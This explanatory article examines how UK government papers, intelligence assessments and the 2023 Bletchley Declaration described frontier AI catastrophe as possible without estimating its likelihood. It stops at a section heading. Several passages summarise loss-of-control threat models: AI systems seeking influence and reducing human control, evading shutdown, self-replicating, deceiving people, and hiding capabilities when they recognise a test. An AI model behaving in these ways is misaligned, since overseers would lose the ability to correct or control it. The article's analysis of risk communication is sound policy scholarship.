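# How governments described catastrophic risk from frontier AI as possible rather than probable, 2023–2025

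## How governments normally state the likelihood of a disaster

Between 2023 and 2025, governments and expert bodies published several official documents on the dangers of advanced AI. The best known are the papers that the UK government released in October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed the following month, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. These documents state that AI could do catastrophic harm and that people could lose control of it, but they mostly do not state how likely these outcomes are. Ministers, legislators and critics have since drawn quite different conclusions from the same sentences.

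In the UK, at least, officials normally do more than say that a disaster is possible. Government departments give percentage ranges for the likelihood of pandemics, blackouts and terrorist attacks, and intelligence analysts use a fixed set of terms for likelihood. The analysts have also applied those terms to AI, but only to a small part of the subject.

### The National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which officials completed in autumn 2022. The register covers 89 risks. A department or agency is responsible for each one and has to estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.

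Before estimating anything, the department has to define the event, because "a flood" is too vague to have a probability. Officials therefore write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after they have discarded highly unlikely variations. They use it for planning, not as a prediction. In an older method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office asked departments for a scenario that was "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. Without a common rule, planners would end up comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

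The likelihood is then the chance that this scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents, weather and disease, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. Departments use data and modelling to estimate the five-year risks. For malicious acts, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5.

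| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: label | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

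Officials score seven dimensions of impact, which cover essential services, the environment and international relations as well as deaths and financial losses, and combine the results. The likelihood scale puts everything above 25% in a single band because the events in the register are all fairly improbable. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%, the second-highest band, based on a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill.

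Departments score the likelihood of a pandemic even though nobody knows the true chance, and thin evidence alone does not excuse them from giving a figure. They attach a confidence rating to the score, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the answer. On the chart for each risk, lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty.

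The method has weaknesses. It depends heavily on the choice of scenario. Before Covid-19, the pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and planners assumed that a plan for flu would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The government has since rewritten the scenario in more general terms. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,001 people and an event that killed everyone would both score 5. Finally, the short time horizon can give slow-developing dangers a low likelihood score. If officials in 2023 had thought a disaster was nearly certain by 2040 but had a negligible chance of happening before 2028, it would have scored 1 for likelihood.

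All of this applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous problems that gradually erode the economy, national security or a way of life, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The 2023 register names several chronic risks but doesn't score them, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) later covered 26 of them separately. The government classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023 and still did in July 2026, so AI has no dot of its own on the chart.

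### The probability yardstick

American intelligence analysts learned early that words can convey likelihood badly. In March 1951 they told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA described the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He had meant that the chance of an attack was about 65%, but a senior State Department official had understood it to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

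The British remedy is a scale that ties each phrase to a range of percentages. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, developed a first version in the early 2000s, and the whole UK intelligence assessment community now uses an updated one. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains it. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the seven phrases:

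| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Defence Intelligence says the ranges have gaps between them because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Analysts also write the phrases without the numbers, because they seldom have quantitative data and "55%" would look more exact than the judgement behind it.

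Analysts using the yardstick must still commit to a judgement. PHIA advises them against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is. Under PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgement should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Analysts separately grade their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to how sound and stable the basis of the judgement is. An analyst can therefore write "likely, with low confidence", which means that the best reading of the evidence puts the chance at 55–75%, but that this reading could easily change.

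"Realistic possibility" is the phrase most likely to mislead an outsider. On the yardstick it means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, but in ordinary speech "possible" can describe something as unlikely as winning the lottery. Officials also use the word in its ordinary sense when they write for the public. In the 2026 guide, the UK government describes a total failure of the electricity network as "highly unlikely" and "still possible" in the same sentence. The guide also calls every risk in the register a "realistic possible" event, though many of them score below 5%. A reader who finds "possible" in an official paper on AI therefore cannot convert it into 40% or any other figure unless the paper states that it uses the yardstick.

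The yardstick is also rather imprecise for the worst disasters. "Remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to 5%, so a one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance get the same phrase. If the outcome is human extinction, the difference between those two chances would change almost any decision about it. The register divides the same range into three bands. Its 2023 edition also prints a slightly different version of the yardstick, which has "realistic probability" instead of "realistic possibility" and widens "highly unlikely" to 5–25%.

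The phrases and the register's scores also give different impressions of the same probability. An event with a 25–35% chance is called "unlikely", which sounds reassuring, but it would fall in or at the edge of the register's highest likelihood band.

### The yardstick at work on AI

In January 2024, less than three months after the Bletchley summit, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, began publicly grading AI risks by likelihood. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covers the next two years and opens with the yardstick, which gives a range of percentages for each phrase. NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, and that easier access for novice criminals would "likely" add to the global ransomware threat. It considered more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025,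 but saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states already had enough malware to train a model that could write new malware able to evade security filters.

The analysts also assumed that the period would see no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. They said the assumption should stay under review but did not estimate how likely it was to hold. Their percentages therefore apply only if the development that most worries people who write about AI catastrophe does not occur.

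NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025 with grades across nearly the whole scale:

- There was a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.
- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to arrive by 2027.
- Critical systems had a "realistic possibility" of becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, provided that defences lagged or stayed as they were.
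- A divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not was "almost certain".

The same analysts warned that technical surprise was likely. Because their judgements carry a date, anyone can check later whether events bore out those judgements, especially the "unlikely" one.

The stated likelihood can change or disappear when an assessment is reported to the public. In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same grade for routine use of AI in cyber operations by China, Russia and other states. But *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks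 on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says the UK "will likely" face such attacks, which on the yardstick lowers the likelihood from 80–90% to 55–75%. Its headline omits the likelihood and says the UK will face them. The headline of the NCSC's own press notice, *Cyber chief* (2026), also omits it and says the country is "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years.

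The NCSC's subject was fairly tractable, because its analysts were looking two or three years ahead at how human attackers with a long record would use a new tool. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment includes a judgement on whether AI systems might escape human control or kill people on a large scale. Whether anyone could have made an honest estimate of that is disputed, but officials had terms for expressing likelihood and were applying them to AI in January 2024.

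### Four kinds of statement

Official documents contain four easily confused kinds of sentence about AI catastrophe. The examples here are invented and all concern the same imaginary event.

- **Possibility claim:** "An advanced AI system could cause a national power failure." The writer holds that the outcome can happen and gives no indication of how likely it is.
- **Cannot-rule-out claim:** "On present evidence, we cannot exclude a national power failure caused by an advanced AI system." The writer holds that the evidence is too weak to dismiss the outcome.
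- **Reported opinion:** "Several experts told us that the chance of an AI-caused national power failure by 2035 is about one in ten." The writer passes on a likelihood without adopting it.
- **Official estimate:** "We judge that an AI-caused national power failure is unlikely before 2030." The issuing body gives a likelihood, in words or numbers, as its own.

Saying that an outcome cannot be ruled out means that nobody has yet shown it to be impossible. The statement can be true even if the outcome later turns out to be impossible. Saying that there is evidence for the outcome is a stronger claim. The severity of an outcome is not evidence for it, but readers can easily read too much into the weaker claim, especially when it concerns something as grave as human extinction.

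Reported opinion tends to cause confusion later, when someone quotes the figure and attributes it to the government that published it. The hypothetical official estimate has the three things that PHIA asks for: a hypothesis, a phrase from the yardstick and a deadline. A reader could check in 2030 whether the hypothesis had proved true.

The wording alone does not always show whether a sentence is an official estimate or only a claim that something is possible. In an NCSC assessment, "there is a realistic possibility" is an official estimate, because the analysts have told readers which scale they are using. In a minister's speech, the same words may mean only that the event is possible.

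### Frontier AI, catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

In 2023, the UK government adopted the term *frontier AI* for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. The NCSC used nearly the same wording in 2025. The definition covers different models as the technology advances. If anyone had estimated in 2023 what frontier AI might do, the estimate would have concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

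A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. The register's examples of harm at the catastrophic level are more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses. Writers on AI often mean something far bigger. Two authorities can both call a risk catastrophic while picturing death tolls that differ by a factor of a million, so the threshold needs checking in each document.

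*Existential risk* is narrower. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, defined it in 2023 as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. Collapse is the vaguer term, since a society can break down to many different degrees. A single likelihood for existential risk would have to cover both outcomes.

*Loss of control* has a looser and a stricter sense. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That wording would cover an AI agent that briefly evaded its monitoring, even if engineers could then switch it off. In the stricter sense, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Even this stricter sense doesn't specify how much harm follows. Existential risk is defined by the harm, and its cause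 could be a person who used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. An estimate of how likely one is therefore doesn't apply to the other.

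## The UK government's frontier AI papers, October 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented them in a speech the next day. In the main paper, officials reported experts' views on the chance of losing control of AI but gave none of their own. In the first annex, government scientists concluded that they could not rule out an existential threat. The second annex graded security risks up to 2025 on the scale used by intelligence analysts, but did not cover extinction or loss of control.

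The main paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023), is a discussion paper for the summit and has no named author. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. According to the acknowledgements, the paper represents neither government policy nor the views of these reviewers.

Annex A is the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). The office drew on more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, university lawyers and sociologists of technology. The words "Not a statement of government policy" appear at the top of the paper.

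Annex B, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (2023), has no named author either. Sunak called it an assessment by "the UK intelligence communities". The press notice, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes it more cautiously, as a report that draws on intelligence assessments among other sources. Annex B has no disclaimer of its own, and the UK Government's web page for the set says only that the discussion paper does not represent government policy.

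### The discussion paper on losing control

The UK Government described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or too risky. In the second, AI systems work to increase their own influence. Such a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal that its developers never intended.

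Officials cited some evidence for the second route. Researchers had seen AI systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and they were considerably more likely to report agreeing with its opinion in a later survey. Other researchers had found that larger models told more persuasive lies in simple deception games, and that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved in copying themselves and surviving online. No system in 2023 could do all of those tasks, and officials judged that these abilities were not yet enough to pose significant risks. The studies support the claim that some of the conditions for a disaster exist, but they give little idea of how likely a disaster is.

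On likelihood, the discussion paper only reports opinions. It cites "many experts thinking the likelihood is very low" and some who argued that the subject distracts from present harms. In the next sentence, "many experts" worry that losing control is "a real possibility" and that the loss could be permanent and catastrophic. Someone who put the chance at 2% could accept both sentences, although they read like a disagreement, because the first is about how probable the outcome is and the second is about whether it is possible and how severe it could be. "Real possibility" is easily confused with "realistic possibility", which means 40–50% on the probability yardstick, but the paper does not include the yardstick among its figures, and nothing suggests that the worried experts had that range in mind.

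Both uses of "many" have little support. For the sceptics, the footnote lists one magazine article, whose title urges readers to focus on the real harm AI causes over "End-of-Humanity Hype". For the worried experts, it lists Hinton and Bengio, and a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 100 AI professors signed that statement, as did the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It shows that concern was widespread among prominent people, but not how probable any of them thought extinction was, because it gives no likelihood.

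The paper is also inconsistent about how many experts hold each view. The section on loss of control first refers to "some experts" who are concerned, and a few paragraphs later to "many". The body of the paper describes "many" sceptics, but in the conclusion only "some" experts think the outcome very unlikely. Someone who read only the conclusion would think there were fewer sceptics.

The officials cited surveys of machine-learning researchers, in some of which the median respondent gave a chance of more than 10% that AI would match human abilities by 2035. They noted that critics had attacked these surveys, and that many researchers, if not most, did not expect such systems within twenty years. They gave no comparable figure for loss of control, which they called "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

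The officials concluded that the risks require further research "regardless of likelihood". The more reasonable reading of this is that research is cheap compared with the possible harm, and so is worthwhile across most of the range of opinion they had reported. It can't be right literally, because a risk with no chance of happening would need no research. Research might also narrow the range of opinion. But the same argument would not justify an expensive or restrictive policy, for which it would matter a great deal whether the chance was 20% or one in a million. The officials also said that they had focused on the evidence for risks, so the paper was not meant to be a balanced assessment of how likely the risks were.

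### Annex A on existential risk

In paragraph 86 of Annex A, the Government Office for Science itself found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future systems could pose an existential threat if they were misaligned or inadequately controlled. It counted a system as misaligned if the system could pursue an objective in ways its developers had not intended.

The office said it could not rule out this threat because it is difficult to predict how AI will develop. It qualified the claim heavily, writing that future systems "could" pose a threat if something had gone wrong with their goals or supervision. It did not claim to have found evidence that they would.

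The claim is broader in the summary at the front of the paper, where the condition is that future AI is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The word "misused" adds disasters in which the AI system does what it is told and a person is to blame. Misuse appears in one of the office's pathways to catastrophe, but not in paragraph 86, where the office argues for the claim.

In the next paragraph, the office wrote that many experts consider existential risk from AI to have a "very low likelihood" and few plausible routes. It did not say how many experts or cite a source. It added that others worried that nobody could independently test claims about hypothetical future systems, and that the debate might draw attention away from more certain risks. The paragraph reports only sceptical views. The opposite view appears earlier, in paragraph 86, where the office mentions calls for governments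 to treat the risk as a global priority. The discussion paper covers the views of experts worried about existential risk at much greater length.

The office said that for such harm to occur, an AI model would first need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, which people might have given it or it might have gained itself. It would then have to be able to manipulate those systems while making people's countermeasures ineffective. The model could cause harm directly or through something like a war that its actions had set off.

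It also listed three pathways that other writers had proposed for "catastrophic or existential" harm:

- **Misalignment:** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goal in a way that harms people. It has to be able to avoid correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure:** Competition leaves one company with such a technical lead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the models that do. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways, through poor safety, poor control and misuse.
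- **Overreliance:** People give AI more and more control over critical systems that they do not fully understand, and become irreversibly dependent on them. When the systems fail, nobody can contain the consequences.

In the summary, the office wrote that an existential threat would require systems that can avoid being switched off. The body of the paper applies that requirement only to the misalignment pathway. In the overreliance pathway, a working off switch might not help, because a society that depended on the system for food or electricity could not switch it off without putting those supplies at risk. The summary therefore makes an existential threat seem to depend on more things going wrong than the office's analysis suggests.

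A list of conditions also doesn't establish how likely the outcome is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three conditions and that each has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. The chance of all three is then about 51%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. The office gave no probabilities for its conditions and no baseline estimate of the risk. It did name capabilities that could make an existential risk more likely, including autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown, cooperation with other AI systems, self-improvement, and enough situational awareness for a model to behave differently in training and in use.

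### "Highly unlikely" and "very low likelihood"

Annex A uses two phrases for the same expert opinion, "very low likelihood" in paragraph 87 (as above) and "highly unlikely" in the summary. They mean much the same in ordinary English, but on the yardstick "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. "Very low likelihood" isn't one of the yardstick's seven phrases. The closest in ordinary meaning is "remote chance", which means at most 5%.

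This sentence would have been the most alarming in the three papers if many experts had put the chance of extinction or societal collapse at 10–20%. An event with that chance of happening within five years would fall in the National Risk Register's second-highest likelihood band, along with a pandemic.

The Government Office for Science may have been using the yardstick. It printed the yardstick, with its percentages, on the last page before the references, and used the same phrases for its own judgements elsewhere in the paper. The office judged it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills, and "highly likely" that a handful of companies would do most of the development work in the near future.

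There is stronger evidence that the wording did not follow the yardstick. The office never stated in the text that its likelihood words followed it, and neither the summary nor paragraphs 86 and 87 mention it. Someone working from the yardstick would have had no reason to replace a defined phrase with an undefined one. The opinion also came from outside experts, and there is no sign that the office had asked them to choose from the seven phrases. The summary is most likely a paraphrase of paragraph 87 in everyday language.

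Even on the yardstick reading, the sentence wouldn't give a usable estimate, because it gives no time frame. It is also unclear whether the experts were judging the overall chance of an existential threat or the chance given that AI was already misaligned, misused or out of control. The two can differ a lot. To use invented figures again, if the chance of such a failure were 50% and the chance of an existential disaster after it were 10–20%, the overall chance would be 5–10%, leaving aside disasters that happened without such a failure.

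The claim that the UK government put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% in 2023 is wrong, because the percentages come from a scale that isn't used in the passage and the opinion was not the government's.

### Forecasts and scenarios

The Government Office for Science explained in Annex A why it distrusted numerical forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It wrote that quantitative forecasts rely on assumptions about the future, may miss relevant factors, can draw on too narrow a pool of experts, and often underestimate or overestimate technological progress. For AI, a forecast might leave out what people could achieve by combining several systems, as well as the effects of regulation, organisational culture and public acceptance. Most of these reasons would apply at least as strongly to forecasts of catastrophe.

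The office had similar complaints about surveys. Researchers had been polling AI experts, business leaders and the public since the early 1970s, but differences in questions and definitions made the answers hard to compare. Some surveys were small or badly designed, or may have attracted unrepresentative respondents. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor whom the office thanks in Annex A, expressed a related worry on the day of Sunak's speech, calling extrapolation "a very inexact process" in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023).

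The range of forecasts supports some of this. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first artificial general intelligence, and some answered "never". The office did not claim that these experts were a representative sample, and it warned that many of those who expected such a system soon had a commercial interest in it.

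These are good reasons for a wide range and a low confidence rating, but weaker reasons for giving no estimate, since departments score pandemics despite similar problems. Those departments can use records of past pandemics, though, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. Annex A doesn't discuss whether a rough, low-confidence verbal estimate would have been possible.

The office used scenarios instead. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed, along with several government departments. A fuller version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Three of the five scores are shown here:

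| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Developers release powerful open-source agents; accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Companies automate many jobs with narrow systems; the public turns against AI | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems fuel fraud and other crime | 3 | 2 | 2 |
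| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what may be a general intelligence; nobody can fully test it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows and investors lose interest | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The scores describe each imagined world, not its likelihood, although they look like those in the National Risk Register. The office gave the scenarios no weights, and it would be a mistake to assign each one a 20% chance. It described them as plausible but said they were not predictions. It deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, because the exercise was meant to confront policymakers with problems, and scenarios in which the government introduces new policies, because readers were supposed to test their own. The 2024 report calls it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030.

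None of the five scenarios ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control. The fourth comes closest, ending with evaluators unable to tell whether the new system is hiding something because it has recognised that it is being tested, and some researchers afraid that the system could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenarios were meant for trying out policies, and they are not evidence for or against the claim in paragraph 86 that the risk cannot be ruled out.

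### Annex B's graded risks

The officials behind Annex B had a narrower task, and they had narrowed it deliberately. Technical progress was so fast, and measuring it so difficult, that they found the security implications hard to assess. They therefore looked only at the main risks, only as far as 2025, and left out military uses. Within those limits they gave many official estimates, and they printed the yardstick at the end:

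| Judgement | Phrase | Range on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Less sophisticated attackers become able to carry out attacks that were beyond them | almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminals take up generative AI as fast as the general population | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical risks rise as AI becomes part of more physical systems | likely | 55–75% |
| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing, by 2025 | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
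| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The phrase "highly unlikely" appears in both annexes, but its status is very different in each. In Annex B, officials use it to give their own judgement of whether a specific event will happen by a set date, and the paper uses the scale's phrases throughout.

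Annex B is less precise about AI-assisted mass killing, the gravest subject it covers. It says generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks and "has the potential" to help terrorists develop weapons, which are claims about possibility. The officials did judge that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hold back sophisticated physical attacks. But they did not estimate how likely it was that anyone would carry out such an attack with AI's help. They had a short horizon and access to intelligence, which evidently let them reach a verdict on automated hacking but were not enough for such an estimate.

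"Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" also said that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. Its list of graded risks could not include those threats, so its estimates don't add up to the total danger from AI, even for the period to 2025.

### Sunak's speech and the headlines

Sunak was more definite about likelihood than the discussion paper. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society, Sunak (2023) said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over this "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said that the consequences would be incredibly serious, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are".

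The papers attribute to experts the view that catastrophe is improbable, while the prime minister gave it as his own view in the speech. His statement falls well short of the kind of official estimate that intelligence analysts give, because it has no timeframe or defined scale. "The most unlikely" may also mean only that loss of control was the least likely item on a list that began with chemical weapons and terrorism.

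Sunak based his case for acting on the severity of the outcome and on who was worried about it. He argued that leaders had a responsibility to take these risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers warned of them. Those warnings call for some caution, because the Government Office for Science judged in Annex A that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. A reputation for powerful models attracts investment, so a company that warns about its own product may be either admitting something against its interests or advertising. Sunak also quoted the statement on extinction signed by many professors, who had less commercial interest in the technology.

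The plans Rishi Sunak announced were consistent with his view that the risk was serious but improbable. The government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models but would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

Earlier in the speech, he had described the papers as "a stark warning". That fairly describes Annex B, but it leaves out the sceptics, whose views take up much of the other two papers' discussion of loss of control. Journalists could therefore choose between an alarming version and a calming one.

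Several press reports emphasised the alarming parts of Sunak's remarks. In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Its opening mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and extinction but omitted Sunak's qualifier "most unlikely". LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) opened by presenting the claim that the risk of extinction should be a global priority as Sunak's own words, although he was quoting a statement by experts, which he clearly endorsed.

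Other reports omitted some or all of Sunak's qualification about likelihood. *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers* (Stickings, 2023) listed "out-of-control machines" with terrorism and child abuse as things that AI could bring "if we get this wrong", although Sunak had separated loss of control from the other risks and called it far less likely. *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, a Reuters report (Sandle, 2023), kept part of the qualification by describing an escape from human control as a "worse-case scenario". That phrase conveys how bad the outcome would be but only hints at how improbable Sunak thought it was.

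In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with the reassurance that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. It also reported that some experts thought the government was still too focused on speculative catastrophes and was neglecting harms that AI was already causing.

None of these five headlines includes a likelihood or the finding from Annex A, and the reports open with Sunak's remarks rather than what the Government Office for Science had written. "Scientists unable to rule out extinction" would have been an accurate headline, but it would have misled readers who took it to mean that the scientists had found evidence for extinction.

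## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, a week after the UK papers came out, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement on AI at Bletchley Park. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that frontier AI has the potential to cause catastrophic harm. It doesn't state how likely that is or when it might happen, and it doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential".

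The Bletchley Declaration deals with catastrophe in only one paragraph. Before that, the governments praise AI's benefits and discuss its risks in daily life, including bias and threats to privacy.

### The paragraph on frontier AI

The paragraph first states without hedging that "particular safety risks arise" from frontier models and from some narrower systems. The governments then wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" of the models, or from "unintended issues of control" relating to whether the models act as people intend. A risk is already a chance of harm, so "may" adds a second layer of uncertainty, and "potential" adds more. On the harms of daily life, the governments wrote that AI "also poses significant risks", with no "may". "Issues of control" is also vague, since it could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody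 can switch off.

The Bletchley Declaration then states, in its most quoted sentence, that "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments trace this harm to the models' "most significant capabilities". They call it possible but do not say how likely it is. The word "even" puts catastrophe at the far end of a range that starts at "serious", but the text sets no threshold for either word, so one signatory could have had a crippled hospital network in mind and another human extinction. The harm might also come from models that nobody had yet built, because the definition of frontier AI includes them.

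The sentence makes a stronger claim than the Government Office for Science had made a week earlier, but about a lesser harm. The office had said only that it could not rule out an existential threat, whereas the signatories asserted that the potential for catastrophe exists.

The governments wrote that the capabilities behind these problems are "not fully understood" and so "hard to predict", that AI is changing at a rapid and uncertain rate, and that investment is accelerating. They concluded that it was especially urgent to learn more about the risks and about "actions to address them", so they were calling for study even of the countermeasures. That conclusion is reasonable, since faster investment leaves less time to learn. But as in the UK discussion paper, the argument supports research much better than it would support a costly restriction.

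The commitments were also modest. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, and to support a research network. Each country would develop its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be transparent. No country took on a duty to test, restrict or halt anything. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager of Oxford said the summit had produced principles for cooperation without a roadmap.

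The next day, a smaller group went further and backed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The draft of 16 October

An earlier draft, dated 16 October and sent to the attending countries, was stronger. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted it in a Bloomberg report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*.

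| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Final text, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control | the most significant risks "arise from" them | substantial risks "may arise from" them |
| What a control problem is | systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
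| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Developers' systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The change from "significant" to "serious" harm probably matters least. Neither word is clearly stronger, and once "dangerous capabilities" had become "significant capabilities", keeping "significant" before "harm" would have repeated the word within a sentence. The final text keeps "catastrophic" but never uses "dangerous". That omission looks deliberate, because "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages that Bloomberg quoted.

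The removal of the clause about systems that "may seek to increase their own influence" matters more, because the clause described how an AI system might work against human control. The final text mentions only possible "issues".

We can infer that somebody wanted a calmer text, but not who. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the EU wanted any agreement to fit its own AI legislation, including that law's attention to control of advanced systems, which gives little reason to think the EU objected to the topic. The British hosts may have been content with the stronger wording. Their discussion paper of 25 October still described AI systems that try to gain influence. The UK government's press release on the day of the Declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", a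 phrase from the draft that is not in the Declaration, though a press officer may have worked from an old version.

The available evidence points mildly against a Chinese objection to the draft, although China is the obvious suspect. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and Sunak's representative for the summit, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that the talks in Beijing felt like "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI had talked to the British visitors about self-replicating AI and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *On the UK Summit* (Mowshowitz, 2023) also reproduces a joint statement by prominent Chinese and Western scientists, who believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Scientists don't negotiate for their governments, so this evidence doesn't rule out a Chinese objection, but it does make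 it unwise to assume one.

### Why so many governments could sign

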